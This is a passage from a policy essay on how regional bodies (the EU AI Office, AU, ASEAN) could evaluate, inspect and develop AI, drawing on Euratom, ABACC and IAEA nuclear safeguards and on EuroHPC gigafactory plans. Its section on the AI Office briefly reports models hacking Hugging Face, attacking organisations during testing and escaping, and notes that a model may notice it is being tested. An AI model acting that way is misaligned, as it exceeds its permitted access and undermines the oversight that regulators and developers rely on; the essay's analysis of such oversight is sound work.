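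Reputation is harder for a regional organisation to share with its members. In October 2026 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, held up Singapore's institute as a model for other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Singapore had helped to lead all three joint exercises, and this visible work probably improved its reputation for safety. The AI Office may gain in the same way, but it is hard to see why another government would trust Bulgaria's own assessments more because officials in Brussels had run Cybench.

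A shared office also tempts its member states to free-ride. Each state can read, for free, public reports that others paid for, but Europe will have too few evaluators if every government leaves the work to the AI Office. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Even if all 38 joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff. Supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150, and uncompetitive pay is slowing recruitment, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

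Relying on one office also means that its mistakes affect every member state at once. Gill wants every country to have some safety infrastructure, whether it builds, borrows or buys its AI. A full institute in each of 27 or 55 states would waste scarce experts, but each government could keep a few people who can read an evaluation and challenge it. Two or three national institutes could also repeat the regional office's most important tests. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest duplicating the interpretation of results when the methods are uncertain, as they clearly are when an AI judge can disagree with human reviewers on 41% of tasks.

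## Could a regional body check compliance with a global AI agreement?

A regional body could probably inspect AI data centres on its own territory and the models companies sell there, but it could check much less of what American and Chinese developers do at home. No global AI agreement provides for inspections yet, so the best evidence comes from nuclear safeguards. These are the records, cameras and visits the IAEA uses to confirm that states are not turning civil nuclear material into weapons. Regional inspectors share this work in Europe and South America.

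### How Euratom and the IAEA share the work

Euratom has inspected Europe's civil nuclear plants since around 1960. Operators report their nuclear material to Euratom, and its inspectors check the reports. It can punish an operator, in the extreme case by taking the material away. In 1973 Euratom and its member states without nuclear weapons signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Euratom sends the IAEA the operators' accounts and its own findings, and the IAEA verifies them.

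The agreement took effect in 1977, and for about fifteen years the two agencies duplicated much of this work. IAEA inspectors either watched Euratom's inspectors or worked in joint teams with them. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that in 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples of material in Euratom countries and Euratom presumably took at least as many, although half the total would have been enough. Each agency was also developing its own video surveillance system.

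In April 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom agreed on a New Partnership Approach, with the rule "one job, one person". An ordinary reactor would get one full stocktaking a year and three quarterly visits, which a single inspector from either agency could make. Euratom could install and remove the sealed cameras, and both agencies would review the recordings together in Luxembourg. They also agreed to share laboratories, research and training.

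The table shows the IAEA's inspection effort before and after the change. A person-day is one inspector at a plant for one day.

| Where | Person-days a year before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | 86% |
| A plant making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel | 650 | 330 | 49% |
| Another mixed-fuel plant | 410 | 290 | 29% |
| All Euratom states without nuclear weapons | about 3,000 | about 1,200 | 60% |

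The 60% figure overstates what the partnership achieved, because two large facilities shut down in the same period and the first mixed-fuel plant was not fully operating. But the German plant suggests that much of the earlier work was unnecessary, and the IAEA moved some of the inspectors' time to the former Soviet states.

A regional inspector did not reduce the IAEA's work until the two agencies agreed who would do what. The founders of an AI agreement could avoid a similar fifteen years of duplication by settling this at the start.

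### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes when they founded ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, in July 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Both countries, ABACC and the IAEA are parties to a single safeguards agreement.

In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections and had 75 facilities under its control, with 98 inspectors and 45 cameras. Marzo (2025) put the total since ABACC's founding at more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced and most carried out with the IAEA. Only three or four inspectors are on a mission on an average day, and ABACC can manage with so few because it borrows them from the two national authorities when it needs them.

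ABACC and the IAEA have to coordinate constantly. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an intense schedule of meetings with the IAEA and the national authorities. The two agencies also train together. For example, ABACC ran a course on Brazil's enrichment plants for six inspectors from each agency.

### Would a region be inspecting itself?

One objection is that a regional inspector answers to the governments it is supposed to check. They appoint its leaders and fund it, and they may prefer to deal with an embarrassing discovery quietly. This happened after about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate under Euratom's supervision left Antwerp by ship for Italy in 1968 and never arrived. The uranium probably went to Israel. Euratom knew it was missing, but the public did not find out until 1977.

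Governments can also weaken a regional inspector before it starts work. In a history of nuclear controls, Ozga (2001) found that states negotiating regional systems set aside desirable measures to protect their political and economic sovereignty.

The IAEA never relies on the regional inspector's verdict. Its then director general, Hans Blix, told its board in June 1992 that a genuine partnership would be acceptable but delegating the IAEA's tasks would not. He said the IAEA had to have all the necessary information and reach its own conclusions. For instance, when Euratom handles a camera, an attached device records where the camera has been, and the IAEA uses seals and other indicators to detect tampering.

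This is a good answer as long as the global agency can afford to use its rights. Each task it stops repeating saves money but makes it rely more on the regional inspectors' honesty. It needs enough staff to repeat some inspections, which it should choose itself and at random. ABACC adds another safeguard by having Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, since inspectors have little reason to cover up for the other country. The 27 EU states are closer partners, so an AI inspector there might be tempted to go easy on a European company that all of them want to succeed.

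A regional inspector can also give states an excuse to refuse stricter global checks. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, wanted buyers of sensitive equipment to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Argentina and Brazil had not signed it, and the group accepted their arrangement with ABACC as a temporary alternative. An AI agreement could prevent this with a rule that regional inspections never reduce the global agency's right of access.

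### What the AI Office may demand

The European Commission's AI Office already has some of the powers an AI inspector would need. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

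The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the source code, the computers that host the model and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Evaluators can get every level of access that the company's employees have, and the Commission can require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

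Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then require a provider to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The maximum fine in *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with €20 billion, it would be:

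3% × €20 billion = €600 million

On paper, the EU AI Office's powers exceed the IAEA's in some ways, since the IAEA cannot fine a company or shut down a reactor. The IAEA reports a breach to its board, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. But the AI Office enforces EU law, and a global agreement would probably contain different commitments. The EU would have to write those into its own law before the office could use its powers to check compliance with them.

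### How the AI Office has used its powers

So far the office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, but Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Besides the requests about safety, the office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

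The office soon faced a harder case. OpenAI had revealed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had reported that Claude attacked three organisations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson warned on 11 September that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. In October the Commission asked both companies about the incidents, and it sent further questions on 6 November.

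ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained to journalists in Lisbon why the Commission was questioning the two companies again. They had filed the incident reports that the AI Act requires, but the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe. It had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. An inspector who depends on company reports will miss incidents that the companies have not noticed.

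It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model still in testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if the courts accept this reading, the office can act only after the escape, which would be too late for an agreement meant to stop dangerous training.

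In December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps as early as that month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information. It had not announced any compulsory evaluation, recall or fine under these powers.

Three civil society groups complain in an open letter that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has started on part of this by preparing secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office's small evaluation team will limit how many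 models the Commission can examine.

### Chips are easier to count than models

A global agreement might limit who owns advanced chips, what data centres do with them, how much computing power a training run uses, or which models a company may release. Nuclear inspection is a better precedent for checking some of these limits than others.

| What to check | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Where the comparison fails | What the AI Office can demand today |
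|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Uranium and plutonium | The same chip can do permitted and forbidden work | No general power to count them |
| Data centres | Reactors and enrichment plants | Most of their work is harmless, and a developer can split a job between sites | Access to computers hosting a model under evaluation |
| Training runs | Enriching uranium | A run leaves no physical residue to sample | The provider's records of the computing it used |
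| Model tests | None | Results depend on the method, and a model may notice the test | Access to the model, including its weights |

Nuclear inspectors work like accountants. They compare what a plant should have with what they find:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 82 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

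The same calculation would work for chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers, but not for a finished model. If someone copies the weights and takes them abroad, the original is still there, so nothing is counted as missing.

Timing is another difficulty. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip first sold in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ a second. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, they reach the threshold in:

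10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A forbidden training run on 100,000 chips would take about three days, so a company could start and finish it between two of the quarterly visits that Euratom and the IAEA planned for reactors. Cameras and seals can show that nobody has moved a chip, but not what the chip has been calculating. Inspectors would therefore need equipment that monitors the chips continuously and can distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work without exposing customers' data.

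The limits would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A training limit that made sense when governments signed the agreement could be far too generous a few years later. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little by comparison, because it depends on physics.

Finally, inspecting a model can itself create a security risk. An evaluator with a copy of the weights has the whole model, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure plutonium without being able to take it away. The EU's rules require outside experts to protect what they receive. A global agency would want similar access to check the regional inspector's work, which would add another place from which the model could leak.

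### Foreign developers and military AI

Most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, and none are in Africa. Euratom can enter a nuclear plant because the plant is in Europe, whereas the AI Office can make demands of an American company because the company wants to sell there. This gives the office considerable influence, but its influence is weak over a developer that keeps a model for internal use or stays out of the European market.

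The US government is more likely to complain that the EU is too hard on American companies than that it is too gentle with its own. President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. The US would be unlikely to accept an agreement that put European officials in charge of inspecting data centres in Texas, so a regional inspector would probably have to stay within its region.

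Nuclear safeguards set a discouraging precedent for inspecting the leading AI powers. *BREXATOM* (2019) explains that states with nuclear weapons have no obligation to accept safeguards and have opened only the facilities they choose. The United Kingdom was the first to do so, under an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA that took effect in 1978. The United States and China might want the same privilege in any AI agreement they led. The nuclear treaty could work despite this privilege because its main aim was to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but an agreement to limit the most advanced AI would fail if it exempted the countries that build it.

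Even in Europe, the AI Office would have no authority over military AI, because national security remains with the member states. Euratom is similarly limited, since its treaty excludes material meant for defence. The IAEA can still hold Germany to its promise not to build a bomb because Germany itself signed the safeguards agreement alongside Euratom. Both the EU and its member states could likewise sign an AI agreement. The AI Office would check commercial models, and each government would deal directly with the global agency about its military systems. Many governments would probably refuse to admit inspectors, and data centres serving both commercial and military customers would be especially difficult to deal with.

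### What the AU and ASEAN would need

Neither the AU nor ASEAN can compel an AI company to hand over documents or model weights. But they would not need a regional AI law to start inspecting. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, cannot make law either, but its inspectors have access because Brazil and Argentina agreed to it by treaty. A group of willing AU or ASEAN states could sign a similar treaty for data centres.

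The treaty would have to give inspectors a right of entry, require companies to keep records of their chips, and specify what happens after a violation. Member states would then need national laws to make companies cooperate. ASEAN would also need a way to report a violation without the consent of the accused government, because its usual rule of consensus would let that government block the report.

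Africa and Southeast Asia are nuclear-weapon-free zones under their own treaties. Each treaty has a commission that can take up complaints, while the IAEA does the regular inspections. A regional AI commission could likewise collect declarations and ask a global agency to investigate, which would take far fewer specialists than doing its own inspections. This would depend on a global agency that does not yet exist.

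For full inspections, the two organisations could borrow people from national authorities, as ABACC does. ABACC has about 1.3 inspectors on call for each facility. At that ratio, a region with 30 large data centres would need around 40, though AI inspectors might have to visit more often than ABACC's do. The organisations would also need secure computers and steady funding, so that a company could not stop an inspection by withdrawing free computing credits.

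ASEAN now has more to inspect than the AU, because Singapore and Malaysia host many large data centres. It could begin with a register of advanced chips. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. A shared register would help both governments trace such shipments, and officials could check it by counting chips, without access to anyone's model. Africa has far fewer large data centres, so the AU could agree on a register and rights of entry before most of the region's centres are built.

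## What would a joint AI development project do for members' capability?

A joint AI project could give small states computing power and research that they could not afford alone. But most of the benefit will go to members that can pay a lot, host the machines or already know how to use them, unless the project's rules reserve some of it for the others. Europe has the largest regional programme of this kind. It has built supercomputers and promised much bigger "AI gigafactories", but by early December 2026 nobody had won a contract to build one.

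A state's capability standing is the computing power, skilled staff and models it can use or build. There are five roles in which a regional body could raise its members' standing.

| Role | What the regional body does | What member states gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Sets up the project and writes its rules | Influence over its purpose | Slow if every state must agree |
| Funder | Pays part of the cost | A smaller bill for each state | The money depends on budget cycles |
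| Host | Provides the site | Jobs and expertise nearby | The benefits collect in one place |
| Buyer | Commits to buying computing time | Access without building anything | Dependence on the seller |
| Distributor | Shares out the time it has bought or paid for | Access for states with no machines | Strong applicants may win most of it |

The EU already plays four of these roles through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking that builds and runs supercomputers with national governments. It does not host the machines, because each one stands in a member state and a national organisation operates it. The AU and ASEAN could most easily start as buyers and distributors, since neither role requires them to make law or run a laboratory.

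### The plan for a "CERN for AI"

Several European politicians and scientists want an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published the most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, in January 2025. The laboratory would study how to make AI systems reliable and how to understand what happens inside them. It would then build the best ideas into advanced models, develop uses for those models and work on hardware. CFG wants the laboratory to eventually be able to advance the most powerful AI in the world.

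The project's programme directors would fund teams in universities and companies, as the US defence research agency DARPA does. In-house staff would do the work that needs close collaboration or tight security.

CFG puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The EU, the member countries and private partners would provide most of it, and the laboratory would earn some money by licensing technology and renting out computers. At the upper figure, the annual cost is:

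€35 billion ÷ 3 = €11.7 billion

That is about 6% of the EU's annual budget and nearly 15 times what Euratom pays towards the ITER fusion reactor each year.

Member countries would have ultimate control of the laboratory through a board of their representatives, and two boards of independent experts would check its work. The founders would be the EU states, the other European Economic Area countries, and trusted research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later in tiers, so the laboratory could expand without giving every member its most sensitive technology.

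Tiers make sense for security, but a country in a lower tier could pay for research and never see its most valuable results. It should know before joining which results it will receive, and it should pay less if it will receive few.

CFG recommends a joint undertaking like EuroHPC as the legal form. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the EU create such a body to run a research programme, with joint funding from the EU, governments and companies. A joint undertaking is fairly quick to set up because the Council of the EU can adopt the rules after consulting the European Parliament, without 27 national ratifications. In July 2025 the Commission proposed adding gigafactories to EuroHPC's work, and the Council adopted the change six months later. Setting up a new institution on the scale CFG proposes would probably take longer, mostly because of the money it would need.

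### Should the laboratory be independent of the EU?

The computer scientists Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories called CAIRNE, think CERN succeeded partly because bodies such as the European Commission did not control it. Twelve states founded CERN in 1954 under a binding treaty, which has protected its funding for decades. It takes only public money, and each member country sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its governing body. Scientists from across Europe work at a single site and take what they learn back to their home countries.

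On this model, a coalition of EU states and like-minded countries would found the AI laboratory. The EU might have no vote, as at CERN, where the members are states and the EU is only an observer.

A joint undertaking is less independent. Under EuroHPC's founding rules, published by EUR-Lex, the Commission may reduce, suspend or end the EU's contribution if governments or companies fail to pay theirs. It may do the same after an evaluation, or start winding up the undertaking. The EU's contribution also depends on the negotiation of each seven-year budget.

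Hoos and Irgens are persuasive about stable funding, but one success cannot establish which of CERN's features caused it. ITER also has a treaty, a single site and public money, yet Europe's bill for building it more than doubled. CERN's job is also easier in that it publishes its results, few of which have immediate commercial or military value. Governments would want much closer control over a laboratory whose models could find weaknesses in other countries' software.

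States could combine the two designs by founding the laboratory by treaty and admitting the EU as a paying member alongside them. EU law permits such membership in research. The treaty would protect the laboratory's mission from the Commission, and the EU could pay for places and computing time for researchers from poorer countries.

### What Europe has built and what it has promised

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 supercomputers, 19 "AI factories" that offer computing and advice to researchers and companies, and 13 smaller support centres called antennas. One of the 12 supercomputers, Alice Recoque in France, is not expected to arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful supercomputers in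 the world.

These machines can mainly train middle-range AI models, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which added gigafactories to EuroHPC's work. The regulation also raised the ceiling on the EU's contribution to EuroHPC from €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion, and participating governments must at least match that contribution.

A gigafactory needs at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factory. In November 2025, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) estimated that each gigafactory would cost €3–5 billion. By July 2026, the EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) had raised the estimate to at least €4–5 billion.

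EuroHPC plans to support up to seven gigafactories. Four medium-sized ones would start with the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips each and grow to 75,000. Three large ones would start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. JUPITER has about 24,000 by the same measure.

| Money | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion | A proposal |
| EU money for the gigafactories' first phase | €1 billion | Available but unspent |
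| EU money for their second phase | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget |
| National money for gigafactories | At least as much as the EU's | Some governments still completing their budgets |
| Private money for gigafactories | At least €20 billion | Hoped for |

The EU will spend the first €1 billion on computing time, paid in instalments over five years, starting when a site is ready to operate. The companies therefore have to raise the construction money themselves, reassuring investors with the EU's promise to buy.

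Bids were originally due on 12 November. In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone proves little, because bidders often wait until the last day. But EuroHPC then gave the medium-sized projects until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish approving their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The large projects now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

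Some companies fear that few European firms want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays reporting by the news site Reporter. The article also says that public money covers only the chips. That understates the coverage, because EuroHPC JU counts storage, networking, cooling and software among the eligible costs, although not buildings or general utilities.

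The headline figures are still hard to reconcile. The EU may contribute no more than 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. To draw the full €5 billion, the seven projects would need to spend:

€5 billion ÷ 0.17 = €29.4 billion

That is almost all of the €30 billion in public and private money that the Commission hopes to attract, and it doesn't include buildings or staff. Either private investors will have to put in much more than €20 billion, or the EU will spend less than its ceiling.

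### How far behind would Europe still be?

The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The EuroHPC tender asks medium-sized gigafactories to reach at least 120 megawatts and large ones 150. If all seven reach the second phase at the minimum size, their combined power will be:

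(4 × 120) + (3 × 150) = 930 megawatts

So Europe's whole programme, at its minimum size, would have slightly less power than one American site has today. The first phase, the only part with EU money available, would have between 120 and 270 megawatts, according to EuroHPC's indicative figures. Bidders may build more than the minimum, and newer chips do more work for the same power, but Colossus 2's owner and its competitors will also have newer chips.

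According to Quartz (2026), the Commission expects the gigafactories and existing AI factories together to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. This would be very useful to a European university or hospital, but it would not put Europe level with the leading American companies, especially as the new sites have up to 18 months to open after contracts are signed in 2027.

CFG's laboratory would cost about as much as the entire gigafactory programme but would concentrate the money in one institution with its own research plan. It too would be a modest competitor, since Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, roughly seven times the laboratory's annual budget. CFG replies that new ideas can partly make up for less money, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made a strong model with relatively few resources. That is a reasonable argument for funding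 research, though DeepSeek's methods are also available to companies with far more chips.

### Who would get the computing time?

Suppose that the 27 EU states paid the whole €11.7 billion a year for a CERN for AI, in proportion to the size of their economies. Romania accounts for about 2% of the EU economy, so it would pay:

2% × €11.7 billion = €233 million a year

What it received would depend on how the members divided the computing time.

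| Rule | A state paying 2% | A state paying 20% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to payment | 2% | 20% |
| Equal shares among 27 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Half in proportion, half by open competition | 1%, plus whatever its researchers win | 10%, plus whatever its researchers win |

Equal shares would nearly double Romania's computing time. But a country paying 20% of the cost would be spending €2.3 billion a year for the same 3.7% of the computing time, and would surely consider building its own data centre instead. Large members might agree to divide a small reserve of computing time equally, but probably not all of it.

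EuroHPC allocates computing time partly by funding and partly by expert review. For its most powerful supercomputers, the EU can pay up to half of the total cost and receive up to half of the computing time. Researchers in any member state can apply for the EU's share, and expert reviewers normally decide who gets it. The host country, or the group of countries that paid with it, keeps the rest.

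If researchers in all 27 states won equal amounts of the EU's half, each country would get about 1.9% of the machine. A sole host would get 51.9%, or 28 times as much as any other country. The host has paid for its larger share, but it also gains experienced engineers and a local community of users.

The EU will have a smaller share of computing time in the gigafactories, because its maximum contribution falls from 50% to 17% and the law ties computing time to the size of the contribution. If member states divided that 17% equally, each would get 0.6% of a gigafactory's computing time. Governments can buy up to about the same share as the EU, and the companies will sell the rest to commercial customers, which could include the American cloud companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

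Eighteen member states have joined the purchase, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Ten of them, including France, Germany and Poland, are candidates to host a site, and the other eight are contributing countries. France has promised to order €100 million of computing from a domestic project.

Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia are outside the joint purchase. Their governments have no reserved share, but their researchers and small companies may still apply for the EU's share of computing time, often free of charge. Without it, these users would have to pay the market price or persuade another government to share its time. The EU's share is therefore the clearest benefit of regional membership for a state that contributes no money.

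### Would weaker members catch up?

Free computing time helps only people who have what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to find, understand and apply knowledge produced elsewhere. A country with few AI researchers will produce few strong applications, so open competition can give most of a shared resource to the countries that need it least.

EuroHPC has some protection against this. Its board monitors how much of the EU's supercomputer time each country receives and can propose extra training. A country that already hosts a supercomputer generally has to wait at least five years after being selected before it can compete to host a next-generation one, which gives other countries a turn.

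The gigafactory tender also divides services into three layers. Experts can work almost directly with the chips, developers can use ready-made tools for training and running models, and public offices and small companies can use finished models without having AI specialists. This last layer will get 50% of the first batch of publicly purchased computing time at medium-sized sites and 40% at large ones. It could spread the use of AI quickly, for example by helping a town council translate documents, but it would do little to help the same country build AI, which requires people who can work at the first two layers.

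Some organisations try to help weaker members by awarding contracts to each country in proportion to what it pays. The European Space Agency, which is separate from the EU, does this, and the practice has helped smaller states develop space companies. It also raises costs, because the agency sometimes has to choose a supplier because of its nationality. It also partly preserves the gap between stronger and weaker members, since a country that pays 2% of the budget gets about 2% of the work.

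For EuroHPC research grants, governments can reserve their own contributions for participants from their own country and veto how EuroHPC uses that money. A talented team whose government has no money to contribute may therefore struggle to join a project, even if the reviewers like the team.

Splitting the work across countries is especially awkward in AI, because training a very large model is easier when the chips are close together. The tender allows gigafactories with sites in several countries, but one site must reach 75,000 chips. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that a group led by the two companies plans to connect sites in Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. If only one site is full-sized, EuroHPC would divide its money among the sites in proportion to their number of chips. In its example, a site with 40,000 chips receives €160 million and one with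 10,000 receives €40 million. Estonia or Latvia could gain a real facility, although the largest site would still get most of the money.

Talent may be harder to share than chips. A well-paid laboratory in one city would attract good researchers from all over Europe, and the countries they left might lose capability even if Europe as a whole gained it. Hoos and Irgens rightly recommend CERN's practice of sending scientists home after a stay. But an AI researcher who returns to a university with no computing power has a good reason to leave again, perhaps for an American company. A fellowship should therefore come with several years of guaranteed computing time at home.

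CFG's external track would also help members' capability, because researchers could join a programme without moving. Its secure in-house track would have the opposite effect, because the more sensitive the work, the less a researcher could teach colleagues after going home.

### Dependence on American chips

Europe's new computing power will come largely from American hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The US government could still restrict exports of these chips despite the letters.

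The United States has already tried to treat EU members differently from one another. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced rules that would have given ten EU countries almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips and imposed limits on the other 17, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped the rules in May before they took effect. If the rules had survived, a shared European computer in Germany could have helped researchers in Poland get around the limits, but Washington might then have made Germany restrict who used it.

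Export controls can also apply to finished models. In 2026, an American ban delayed the EU cybersecurity agency's access to Mythos. A regional project protects its members from such controls only if it can train useful models itself or keep copies of open ones. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European-designed chips later, but even those would probably depend on factories and suppliers outside Europe.

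### What African and Southeast Asian states could share

The proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which has not started, is bigger than CFG's laboratory and about 100 times the AU's annual budget. The AU can help promote the fund, but almost all of the money would have to come from governments, companies and foreign donors.

Most existing computing capacity is private or national. In 2025 the African technology company Cassava announced plans for an AI data centre in South Africa with about 3,000 Nvidia chips, followed by sites in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The AU has no reserved share of this capacity. South Africa's national computing centre has given universities in neighbouring countries parts of retired foreign supercomputers. It also trained people to run them, so the universities gained skilled staff even though the machines were old.

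The AU could do something useful with much less than $60 billion. Suppose it spent $30 million a year, or 5% of its budget, on renting chips similar to the H100 at $2 an hour:

$30 million ÷ $2 = 15 million chip-hours

That would keep about 1,700 chips running all year, or 31 for each of the AU's 55 members. This is far too few to train a leading model, but the Ugandan speech-recognition study mentioned earlier needed only about 20 hours on one high-end chip, so the same money could support many projects to adapt and test models in African languages. The AU could also bargain for a lower price than 55 governments would get by buying separately.

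Some African researchers can also use Europe's supercomputers. The EU's share of EuroHPC time is open to countries associated with its Horizon Europe research programme, such as Tunisia, and EuroHPC's board may admit users from elsewhere in justified cases. An agreement between the EU and the AU could turn these exceptions into a regular allocation. WAICO's plans to help countries build AI skills might provide another route.

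ASEAN's central budget is too small to pay for much computing. ASEAN would do better to negotiate a joint purchase from data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, with each government paying for its own share and the richer ones also funding a reserve for Laos, Cambodia and Timor-Leste.

### Joining an American project instead

EU states might gain more capability by joining a project led by the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership in which the US, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together. Allies would have a strong reason to join because they would get access to advanced chips. The paper argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country.

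For most EU members, a small share of the best American model would be worth more than a large share of a weaker European one. But the US could withdraw access during a dispute, or invite France and Germany and leave out Bulgaria. If the EU negotiated as a single partner, it could insist on access for all 27 states and use its large market and AI law to bargain. Member states would still need to take part directly on national security.

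### Would another project make the race worse?

Developers who fear that a rival is close behind have less time to test their models, so a new regional project could raise its members' capability while making everyone less safe. CFG hopes to avoid this by focusing on trustworthy AI. Yet it also presents Stargate, a $100 billion American data centre plan, as a reason for Europe to strengthen its own industry. China could easily see a European or allied project as a reason to do the same.

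A joint project's effect on the AI race depends on whether it adds a competitor or replaces existing ones. An allied partnership that merged several American developers would leave fewer companies racing each other, though China might speed up in response. A European laboratory would add a competitor, but with a budget of €11.7 billion a year, it would probably start too far behind to worry the leaders. It would therefore make the race more dangerous only if it succeeded.

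The founders could limit that danger by agreeing not to train anything more powerful than the best existing models until independent evaluators approved. CFG's plan to give member countries ultimate control would let them enforce such a rule. But governments that had each paid hundreds of millions of euros a year would be under pressure to produce something impressive, and they might find the rule much harder to keep once the laboratory had caught up.

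A cheaper laboratory could study and adapt open models trained by others. It would build the members' expertise without adding a competitor at the frontier, but they would still depend on American and Chinese developers continuing to release good models.

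## Does a shared regional seat give weaker states more say?

A shared regional seat gives weaker states more say in groups that would otherwise leave them out, but it can reduce their influence in bodies where each already has a vote. The AU is the best case to study because it has both a full seat in the G20 and a written plan for acting together on AI. So far, its seat has given it access to meetings but little visible influence over AI rules.

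### What a small state gains and loses

A small state may have nobody who can follow AI negotiations full time. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists other obstacles: most meetings take place in rich countries that are expensive to travel to, governments often lack information about the meetings, and some discussions are too technical for the officials who attend. A shared team of specialists could attend on behalf of all member states and negotiate from a common text. The team would also have more bargaining power, because rejecting its text would disappoint 55 governments instead of one.

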